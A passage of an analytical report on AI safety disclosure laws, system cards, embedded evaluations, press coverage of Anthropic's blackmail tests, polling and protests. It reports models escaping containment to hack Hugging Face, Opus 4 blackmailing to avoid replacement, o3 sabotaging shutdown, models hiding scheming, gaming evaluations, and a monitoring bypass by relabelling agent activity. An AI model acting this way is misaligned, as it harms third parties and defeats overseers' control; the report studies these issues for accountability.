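California's SB 53 makes some of these voluntary practices mandatory. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers internal use as well as released products. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. They can include these in a system card. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full version for five years.

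The duty to publish under SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer that found its model was giving bad advice to people in distress would usually have no duty under this law to publish the finding. Even for catastrophic risks, a summary is enough, and the law does not specify how much detail about methods the summary must contain.

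Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. SB 53 exempts these reports and summaries from requests under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers won't learn from it which company had which incident.

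New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois goes further on outside checks. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the state's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. These developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), gives 2028 as the first year of audits. An auditor could provide an outsider's verdict on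 whether a company follows its own rules, which no system card can, but a company with undemanding rules would find it easy to pass.

In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk, and they must generally have independent external evaluators test such models. They need to publish only summaries of the framework and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

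So officials in California and Europe receive information that voters do not. This helps officials who act without waiting for the public to complain, but does little for journalists and campaigners, who cannot object to a finding that only the regulator has seen.

### Models that never reach the public

A company normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, and release also triggers the model report required by SB 53. A company that keeps a model for its own use does not have to publish either. Developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to write code and do research, so the public may know least about the most capable models.

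AI models can also do harm without being released. In 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was partly due to weaknesses in how OpenAI had contained the models, and Charnock and colleagues observe that no outsider had meaningfully examined such internal controls beforehand. Third-party testers had mostly connected from outside to models about to be released, so they could learn nothing about the developer's own network.

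Testing only the finished model can also hide what changed during training. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. Apollo Research has warned that a model may scheme (covertly pursue a goal of its own) more as training goes on, then stop showing it in its written reasoning. In that case, someone who tested only the final version would see no problem. Developers have the intermediate versions and could let others test them, but a system card normally describes the model that users will get.

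Some information about internal models does become public. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested some of the developers' best internal models and sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, internal use and monitoring. The answers included facts the companies had not published. On 5 November 2026, METR also published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the launch was Anthropic's first since that assessment. Both METR reports depended on the companies' cooperation.

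### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, to examine what testers cannot see from outside. They have about the same access as employees who assess similar risks. They test internal systems, question staff and read internal records, and can check each source against the others. Governments already place inspectors inside companies in other industries. The American nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

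METR carried out the first one at a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity, so the monitoring missed it entirely. A test of the model alone could not have revealed this, because the flaw was in the software around it.

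Even evaluators who work on site at an AI developer may see only part of what happened in an incident. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

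How much the public learns depends on what the evaluators may publish. Charnock and colleagues describe four options:

1. Nothing, not even that the assessment took place.
2. A statement naming the developer and giving the purpose and dates of the assessment.
3. A summary of the findings and recommendations, with the access that evaluators had and the main limitations.
4. A detailed report that also sets out the methods and evidence.

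The second option might be worse for accountability than the first, because people could take the mere fact of an assessment as a sign that the company passed. A summary lets outsiders ask what the company has done about each recommendation. Only a detailed report lets them judge whether the evidence supports the findings, but it also carries the greatest risk of exposing a weakness before the company has fixed it.

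A developer with the right to make cuts can remove much of the detail from a report. In the OpenAI investigation, OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the scope and terms, although the published report explained how significant the cuts were. METR controlled the text of the *Frontier Risk Report* but left out some supporting context without marking every omission. Some agreements might also let the developer block the findings altogether, as long as the public learned that an assessment had occurred.

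Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a stricter rule under which the developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but could not remove findings for being unfavorable. "Commercially sensitive" is open to some interpretation, since a bad safety result can drive customers away. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators keep editorial control, state whether any cut affects their conclusions, and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted and a plan for carrying them out.

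Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators on a continuing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised them employee-like access. Continuing access matters for honest disclosure as well as thoroughness, because a company that decides case by case when to invite evaluators can invite them when it expects a good result. Both promises are voluntary, and the two assessments so far were short and narrow.

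### Whether the published results could support a judgement

The largest developers now routinely publish safety test results for the models they release, so in a basic sense the first step of the chain occurs. It is still unknown how often a developer publishes any particular worrying finding, and none of these studies can replace the invented 90% with a real number. Researchers can count the evaluations in system cards and score the promises in frameworks, but they cannot count the findings that companies withheld, or the problems that nobody found because nobody ran the right test, as with Anthropic's monitoring before METR arrived.

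A card that includes a bad result can support a judgement against the developer, as with the low refusal rate that Anthropic reported for Opus 5.5. Critics can cite that result without first proving it, because the company has already vouched for it.

Showing that a company broke its own rules is harder, because the rules are often vague. SaferAI's researchers found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major actions, including pausing development. Anthropic's framework at the time allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. A reader who compares a card with a framework like this will seldom find a clear breach. SB 53 allows fines for companies that violate their own frameworks, but SaferAI's researchers thought it was legally unclear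 what would count as a violation.

Published results are least useful for showing that a test was too easy, that the company left out a failure, or that it is running a more dangerous model internally. A critic can raise these suspicions but usually needs a leak, an incident or an outside investigation to confirm them. Relying on published results also makes comparisons between companies unfair, because someone who searches system cards for evidence of carelessness will find the most against developers who report their bad results in detail and very little against a developer who publishes almost nothing.

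## Reach and comprehension: who learns what the tests found

Reach and comprehension need separate evidence because a published test result can reach millions of readers and mislead most of them, or reach only a few hundred specialists who understand it well.

### How far results travel

The obvious measures of reach are how many people open a system card, how many news stories mention a given result, and how many members of the public can recall it. These figures are hard to find. Even a download count would be a poor measure of readership, because many people who open a 120-page document will read only a page or two.

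Studies of news coverage tend to treat AI as a single subject. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a comparison of AI news across world regions, found that North American coverage stresses caution more than innovation or collaboration. North American news also had a negative slant generally, so the emphasis on caution need not be connected to safety tests. A negative story about AI may be about jobs or electricity bills instead.

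Surveys also ask broader questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans how much they had heard about AI, Caltech (2026) asked registered voters which technology companies they had heard of, and Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears. The figure that comes closest to measuring awareness of a particular failing is from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), in which 46.6% of Americans had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up. Chatbot users can discover that fault for themselves, and reporters have written about it for years, so few results from system cards are likely to be better known.

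Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) found that half of the 2,000 adults it surveyed were not familiar with Anthropic's chief executive. This is a rougher hint of reach, because someone can easily remember a story about an AI model without knowing who runs the company. A survey that asked people whether they had heard of one specific test, and what happened in it, would measure both reach and comprehension at little cost.

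### The people who read the documents

Whether low public awareness matters depends on whom the documents are for. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the people who need this information are those who, like him, follow AI closely to prevent harm, a group he calls "a minority in the world" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*). On Lambert's view, a system card could meet Peixoto's publicity condition with a few thousand readers. But if the aim is accountability to the public, those readers also have to pass on what they learn.

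Specialist reporters can question the company directly, as Axios did at Anthropic's developer conference on the day Claude Opus 4 came out. Independent writers often go into more detail. Willison, a software developer with a widely read weblog, reproduced the main passage about one of the Opus 4 tests, including the instructions to the model and the exact rate. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, worked through Anthropic's follow-up study. Watchdog groups such as SaferAI compare developers, and outside evaluators publish their own results. For instance, a few days after the Opus 4 launch, Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

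These intermediaries resemble the techno-mediators of *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and Accountability*, but they need skill in evaluating experiments rather than in programming. A system card is already in prose and includes the developer's conclusions, so the hard part is judging whether the experiments support them. A better fit is the broader word "info-mediators", which Peixoto uses in *Open Data and Citizen Engagement*, on his blog DemocracySpot.

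AI's intermediaries are also in a weaker position because a system card usually gives them only totals, whereas someone with a government's raw spending data can recalculate the totals and show that the official summary is wrong. Anthropic narrowed this gap for one set of tests by releasing the code for its follow-up study so that other researchers could run the scenarios themselves.

### The blackmail test

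Probably the best-known result from any system card comes from tests described on page 28 of Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

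Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did this in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Opus 4's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

The same passage contains two qualifications. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could either use blackmail to improve its chances of survival or accept replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called extreme actions of this kind "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models.

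A rate of 84% can be consistent with "rare" because it applies only within the scenario:

P(blackmail) = P(situation arises) × P(blackmail | situation arises)

The test estimated how often the model would blackmail someone in such a situation, but not how often the situation would come up. If it came up in one task out of 100,000 (an invented figure), a model that blackmailed 84% of the time would do so in about 8 of every million tasks. A reader who took 84% for the model's general rate would overestimate that rate by a factor of 100,000.

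Reporters found the passage within a day, and most of the qualifications disappeared from the headlines. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, makes it sound as if the threat of removal alone caused the blackmail. The article itself was careful to mention the fictional company, the forced choice and the model's preference for ethical means. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that the emails were fictional and that the model had tried less drastic steps first, but left out the rate and the forced choice. Ynetnews' headline, *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, replaced the imaginary engineer with Anthropic's real staff. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived".

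PC Gamer put the 84% in its headline and explained in the text that the figure needed context. The headline also reported that an outside researcher had found the model more prone to strategic deception than any other frontier model. Apollo Research had said this about an early version, which it advised Anthropic not to deploy. Anthropic then trained the model further and believed that the finished Opus 4 behaved roughly like other released models, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished version.

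The press also chose which finding to spread, and the blackmail test, in which the model threatened to expose an affair, made a better story than the others. Anthropic wrote in the card that many of its most concerning findings were about early versions of Opus 4 following harmful instructions too readily, including requests to plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic fixed this partly by restoring a training dataset it had left out by accident. That omission is better evidence of how carefully the company works than the blackmail test is.

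### A year of retelling

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a fuller study of 16 models from several developers. It reported two new rates for Opus 4, which blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs when it faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and in 86% when it faced replacement without the goal conflict. Anthropic said that it had repeatedly revised its prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more often, and that it knew of no such misbehavior in real use. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, was accurate but gave only the highest rate. With the same prompt, GPT-4o blackmailed in 15% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

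By then three different rates for the same model were in circulation, each correct for its own setup, and later accounts mixed them up. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in the test. Anthropic had blamed the behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil, and Fortune built its coverage around Elon Musk's joke that he might have contributed. In that article, *‘Maybe me too’*, Rogelberg (2026) wrote that across 16 models Claude threatened blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios. But nine of the 16 models came from other developers, and the 96% was the blackmail rate over 100 runs of a single scenario.

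Her headline also referred to Claude blackmailing "users", but the target was a fictional executive. Anthropic is partly responsible for this error, since it wrote in its own study that Opus 4 "blackmailed the user 96% of the time".

By then the story had reached business television, where people both overstated and understated what the models had done. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said that every model had burrowed into systems it had no authority to enter. Anthropic had given the models access to the emails. David Sacks, co-chair of the American president's council of science advisers, replied that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times and that the model was in effect following instructions.

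Sacks was right that the researchers had tuned their prompts, but Anthropic says it never told any model to blackmail anyone. When it explicitly told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, rather than to zero as it would have if the model were simply obeying.

The articles name Anthropic's card or study as their source, so the coverage can be traced to what Anthropic published. A result on page 28 of a technical document can therefore reach national television. Few results are as vivid, though, and most will get much less coverage. Specialists who follow the field probably hear of most important findings within days, while the wider public hears of a few striking ones. Nobody seems to have measured how many people hear of them.

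### What a reader needs to know

Even someone who reads the original passage needs to know more than a single percentage, including how hard the testers tried to draw the behaviour out. More effort makes a reassuring result more trustworthy in a test of dangerous abilities, but in a test of misbehaviour it makes the rate less typical of ordinary use, because the testers are searching for situations where the model behaves worst.

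Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched in this way in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and warn readers not to rank models by the results. A model may look better only because the researchers spent less time looking for its weak spots. They also ran each scenario only 20 times per model. In one scenario, about an AI research project, Claude Opus 4.7 interfered without authorisation in 2 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5. The 95% confidence intervals for those rates are about 3% to 30% and 11% to 47%, so the difference could easily be chance.

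Readers also need a baseline to interpret a rate. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often than earlier models, which did so in a "noticeable fraction" of runs. Without a number for the earlier models, readers can't tell whether Opus 4's 84% was a small or large increase. The follow-up study has a better comparison. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone, so those pressures caused the behaviour. For a test of how much a model helps people develop weapons, a useful baseline would be how well the same people do with an ordinary search engine.

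A threshold is the test result at which a developer has promised to act. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, and Axios explained that this was largely because the model might help people make nuclear and biological weapons. Goldman mentioned the safeguards right after the headlines about blackmail and scheming but didn't give the reason for them, so a reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had added them because of the blackmail.

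The hardest thing to judge is whether the model recognised the test. In a further experiment, Anthropic instructed Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or in real use before acting. Over 500 runs, it labelled the scenario a test in 64.8% and real in 21.4%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it labelled real and 6.5% of those it labelled a test. The overall blackmail rate was therefore between 16% and 30%, depending on how often it used blackmail in the runs without a verdict. This is far below the rates in the main experiments.

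This could mean that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, so tests make them look safer than they are. Anthropic leans towards this interpretation, but it also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

Perfect scores are also hard to interpret, because a model may do well on a test without behaving better in other situations. Anthropic found that training a model on scenarios close to the blackmail test could lower its blackmail rate without improving its behaviour on a broader assessment. GPT-6 Astra's honeypot test raised the same doubt.

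### How readers cope with labels

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) studied how people read simpler summaries of AI systems by showing interviewees prototype labels that graded AI models with colours. The interviewees liked the labels, and one called them "informative at a glance", but some misunderstood them and suggested adding a second page to explain the measurements. The interviewees also disagreed about whom the labels were for.

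*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) proposes a card that explains AI risks and benefits to ordinary people. It draws on earlier research about warnings, which found that red makes people in several cultures perceive more risk and that people often can't tell whether orange or yellow means greater danger. A designer could therefore change how dangerous a model seems by changing the card's colors, even if the test results stay the same.

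Experiments on how lay people or policymakers interpret real safety results from frontier models are hard to find. A simple experiment would give some people the BBC's headline and others page 28 of the system card, then ask both groups how often Claude blackmails the people it works for.

Until someone does this, the evidence on comprehension is mostly indirect. Developers often publish enough for a careful specialist to interpret a result, as Anthropic did with the forced choice. But a business reporter, a corporate adviser and a presidential adviser, who all had more reason than most people to get the blackmail study right, each got important parts of it wrong.

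### Audit Cards and EvalCards

Two groups have proposed standard formats that would make test results easier to interpret. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls for every report to state who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Reports should also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

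Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025 on these points, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers examined and 1.15 on how, but only 0.35 on access and resources. They averaged 0.15 on the selection and payment of testers, because only three of the 20 included any information about it. The scores measure openness, not quality, so a report that disclosed and justified a lack of review would get full marks for review.

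An audit card would help specialists answer questions about effort and access. It would not have fixed the coverage of the blackmail test, because Anthropic had printed the forced choice on the same page as the 84% figure and some reporters still left it out. Staufer and colleagues also recommend a summary for non-technical readers, which might do more good if it put the number and its main qualification in one sentence, because that is harder to quote misleadingly. The summary could say, "When we left the model no choice except blackmail or replacement, it chose blackmail in 84% of runs."

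In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) put more weight on brevity. They reviewed 68 papers and found that jargon and scattered documents keep readers, especially non-experts, from finding and understanding results. Their card is a short table of tests, scores and methods, with space for safety tests and outside risk assessments. They want developers to provide a clear procedure for challenging the card's claims and to link to the card wherever people get access to a model, which would help it reach more people.

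Their worked examples show that a table makes missing results obvious but can omit what a reader needs to interpret a number. On the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, every safety field is empty, so a reader sees at once that the researchers found no safety results to report. The card for OLMo 2, another small model, gives a safety score of 80.6 but no metric, so the reader cannot tell what the score measures. In such a table, the blackmail test would be a row containing "84%", and the forced choice would appear in a footnote at best.

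An EvalCard that linked to an audit card would give readers a quick overview and the context behind it. Intermediaries would benefit most, since they are the readers likely to follow the link. Dhar and colleagues recommend testing future formats on their intended readers, which would show whether anyone else benefits.

### Whether a model could have a grade

Diners in Los Angeles could read a restaurant's hygiene grade at a glance, and a letter grade for an AI model would be just as easy to understand. But the grade would be valid only if it measured something fairly stable across tests, and Anthropic's follow-up study suggests that misbehaviour is not. Claude Sonnet 3.7 resorted to blackmail in 65% of runs, but in a related test it leaked confidential documents to a competitor in only 4%. For Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model, the figures were 9% and 76%. The Qwen model would therefore get a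 much better grade than Claude for blackmail but a much worse one for leaks, and averaging the two results would hide which kind of misbehaviour each model is prone to.

A grade would also have to specify which safeguards were in place, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. And it would give developers a reason to train for whatever it measured. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but Anthropic found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

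Anthropic already uses a simple scale, and it has reached news readers. Axios reported near the top of its article that Opus 4 was the first model the company had placed at Level 3 of four. But the company assigns the level itself, based mostly on what a model could contribute to weapons. A higher level also means a more dangerous ability and stronger protection against it, so customers can't treat the level as a safety score.

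A narrower verdict is more likely to be valid. An outside evaluator could state that a particular version of a model, with its safeguards on, stayed below a published threshold for one kind of harm on a given date. This would be nearly as quick to read as a letter, but people would need several verdicts for each model and would have to remember that none covers untested risks.

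## Public reaction: who objects, and to what

People who object to a test result need a way to make the developer or the government notice. Voters have elections, customers can cancel their subscriptions, investors can sell their shares, and employees can protest or resign. Campaign groups can organise any of them, and anyone with a legal claim can sue. Most of these groups protested about AI in 2025 and 2026, sometimes in large numbers, but they were usually reacting to an accident, a broken promise or a general fear of AI, and seldom to a result in a system card.

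### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

The best-documented protest about safety tests began because Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised such reports three times: to the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. At Seoul, developers also agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in assessing their models' risks.

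Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch there was no report because the release was "experimental". Yet Google had just opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people according to TIME.

The first card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was a few pages long, with a brief section on safety and nothing about external testers. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with specific results and concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking but was not yet dangerous. Google now mentioned external testers but did not name them. It did not name them in its later technical reports either, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

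PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Volunteers from its British branch emailed their members of parliament and asked them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty parliamentarians had signed when the group published it on 29 August. The list in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) has since grown to 63, of whom 14 sit in the House of Commons. The others belong to the House of Lords or to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They made three demands:

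1. Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
2. It should publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models.
3. For each release, it should name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested the model, and say when they did so.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also told TIME that the British government's AI Security Institute and three firms, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested the model, but that it had given the institute access only after the release. Google had declined to give Fortune this information in April.

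Whether Google broke its promises is partly a matter of interpretation. PauseAI accused it of breaking only the spirit of the promise to assess models before deployment, since developers had agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI had a stronger case on government testers, because Google had promised to explain their role and then would not answer a direct question about it.

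The campaign therefore got most of its third demand, but only for one model and five months late. Google's reply didn't promise anything on the other two demands. The publication rules in SB 53, in force since January 2026, cover much of the second demand, but California's legislators had started on that bill before the letter, so the campaign can't take credit for it.

The parliamentarians objected to missing information. Their letter does not mention Google's finding about hacking, which had been public for four months when they signed. A missing report is much easier to object to than a bad result, because anyone can compare the date of a release with the date of its model card without judging the tests. In this case, the standard came from Google's own promises. The protest also led back to the first step of Peixoto's chain, because Google responded by disclosing more rather than by changing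 the model.

Other companies had done much the same. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). xAI had released Grok 4 in July without one. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group targeted Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### What voters tell pollsters

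Most Americans want AI companies to be required to publish their safety test results. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,690 adults about making AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on their strongest models. 55% strongly supported the idea, 34% supported it and 11% opposed it. These shares add up to 100%, with no one counted as having no opinion, so the true level of support is probably somewhat lower.

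The same people knew much less about an actual safety dispute. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Evidently, many people who want companies to publish results will not follow those results themselves. They may expect specialists to read the results for them, which would be reasonable, but support for disclosure is then poor evidence that the public reacts to what companies disclose.

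Later polls found similar majorities for caution. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a national survey published on 30 September, found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This result is more informative because the question mentioned a possible drawback. When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do about the pace of development, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

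Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October, up six points since December 2025. Navigator also asked people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December to 11% in August, then faster, to 16% in September and 21% in October.

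Those two months followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and included news of several more incidents. OpenAI also published the system card for GPT-6 Astra in early September, so timing alone can't rule out a published evaluation as the cause. But most people in Verasight's June survey could not judge a safety dispute that was in the news, and it seems unlikely that many of them started reading system cards over the summer. Quinnipiac introduced its own poll by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

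Even voters who cared about AI had no obvious way to vote on it in the November midterm elections. In Labow's survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party would do a good job. In Navigator's survey, 61% named inflation as a top-five issue, nearly three times the share that named AI. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the Democrats won back control of Congress and now stress the need for regulation. Because inflation ranked so far ahead of AI, the result can't be read as a verdict on the industry, let alone on a particular test.

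### Where people had a ballot

On the same day, 3 November, some Americans did vote directly on a question about AI. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict the building of data centres. The industry lost nearly all of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reports a single industry win, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

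Opposition to data centres is much less widespread than support for publishing safety tests. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 citizens early in 2026, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Opposition was probably stronger in the places where the measures reached the ballot. Still, a moderately popular cause won dozens of ballot measures in one day, while the 89% who want companies to publish their safety tests had nothing comparable to vote for.

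The difference between public reactions to data centres and to AI models lies in what Peixoto calls political agency. A data centre needs land in a particular county, and residents can vote on it before construction starts. They also know what they stand to lose, because they pay the electricity bills. A developer releases a model everywhere at once, without a vote in any town or state. The harm described in its system card may never happen, or may happen to somebody far away.

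### Employees

Employees can learn test results before a system card is published, because some of them run the tests and others can hear about the results at work. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and by the following day more than 1,200 had signed. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down, in case that becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later described the letter as a call for a slowdown.

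The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, so it is hard to see this as employees calling their employers to account. In a comment quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The usual answer is that a company that stops alone will fall behind less careful rivals, which is why the signatories wanted the government involved. Other critics suspected the big companies of seeking rules that would keep out competitors.

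Several things prompted the letter. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as following the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed days earlier. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many people had "a general sense of uneasiness" with many causes. The signatories wrote about AI that speeds up its own development. Anthropic had published research on that in June, reporting that Claude was writing most of the company's code, and had called for a verifiable way to pause. That research probably influenced the letter, but it was a study of how Anthropic works, not a safety evaluation of a model.

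TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes an earlier letter in which nearly a thousand employees of the two companies pressed their own employers to resist the American military's demands for looser limits on how it could use AI. Their grievance came from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not from test results.

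Resignations are harder to interpret because employees may be reacting to test results that outsiders have not seen. Mission Local reports that an Anthropic researcher publicly left the company over AI's safety risks. If the researcher was reacting to unpublished results, the testing contributed to the protest but the publication of results did not.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. The nonprofits want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on that date. They also want to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable AI, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026).

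The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which private parties can sue only if they have lost money or property. They say that the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work. The suit calls five practices unlawful, as listed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
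- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing AI that hacks other people's computers
- releasing AI that its developers may lose control of

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the four groups filed together, begins with the Hugging Face break-in. It then describes other incidents, including an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that another agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Next, it presents warnings from company leaders. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These opening pages cite news stories, interviews and a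 securities filing, but no system card.

The plaintiffs had good reasons to start there. A judge can understand a chief executive's prediction without technical knowledge, and the company can hardly call it ignorant. A system card may be more useful to the defendants, because it normally explains why the company thought it acceptable to release the model. A card could still help the plaintiffs with the third practice on their list, since a developer that places its own model above a threshold for weapons has more or less conceded that the model is dangerous without safeguards.

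The complaint does involve testing in another way. Hetzscholdt writes that the complaint describes agents manipulating the environments developers were using to evaluate them, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of hacking ability. In these cases the plaintiffs object to what the models did during testing and care little about the scores a system card would report.

Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems substantial but doubts that it justifies the order the plaintiffs want. He thinks the plaintiffs tend to assume that people can't control a system they don't fully understand, even though people manage aircraft and medicines whose behaviour they can't predict with certainty.

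### Customers and investors

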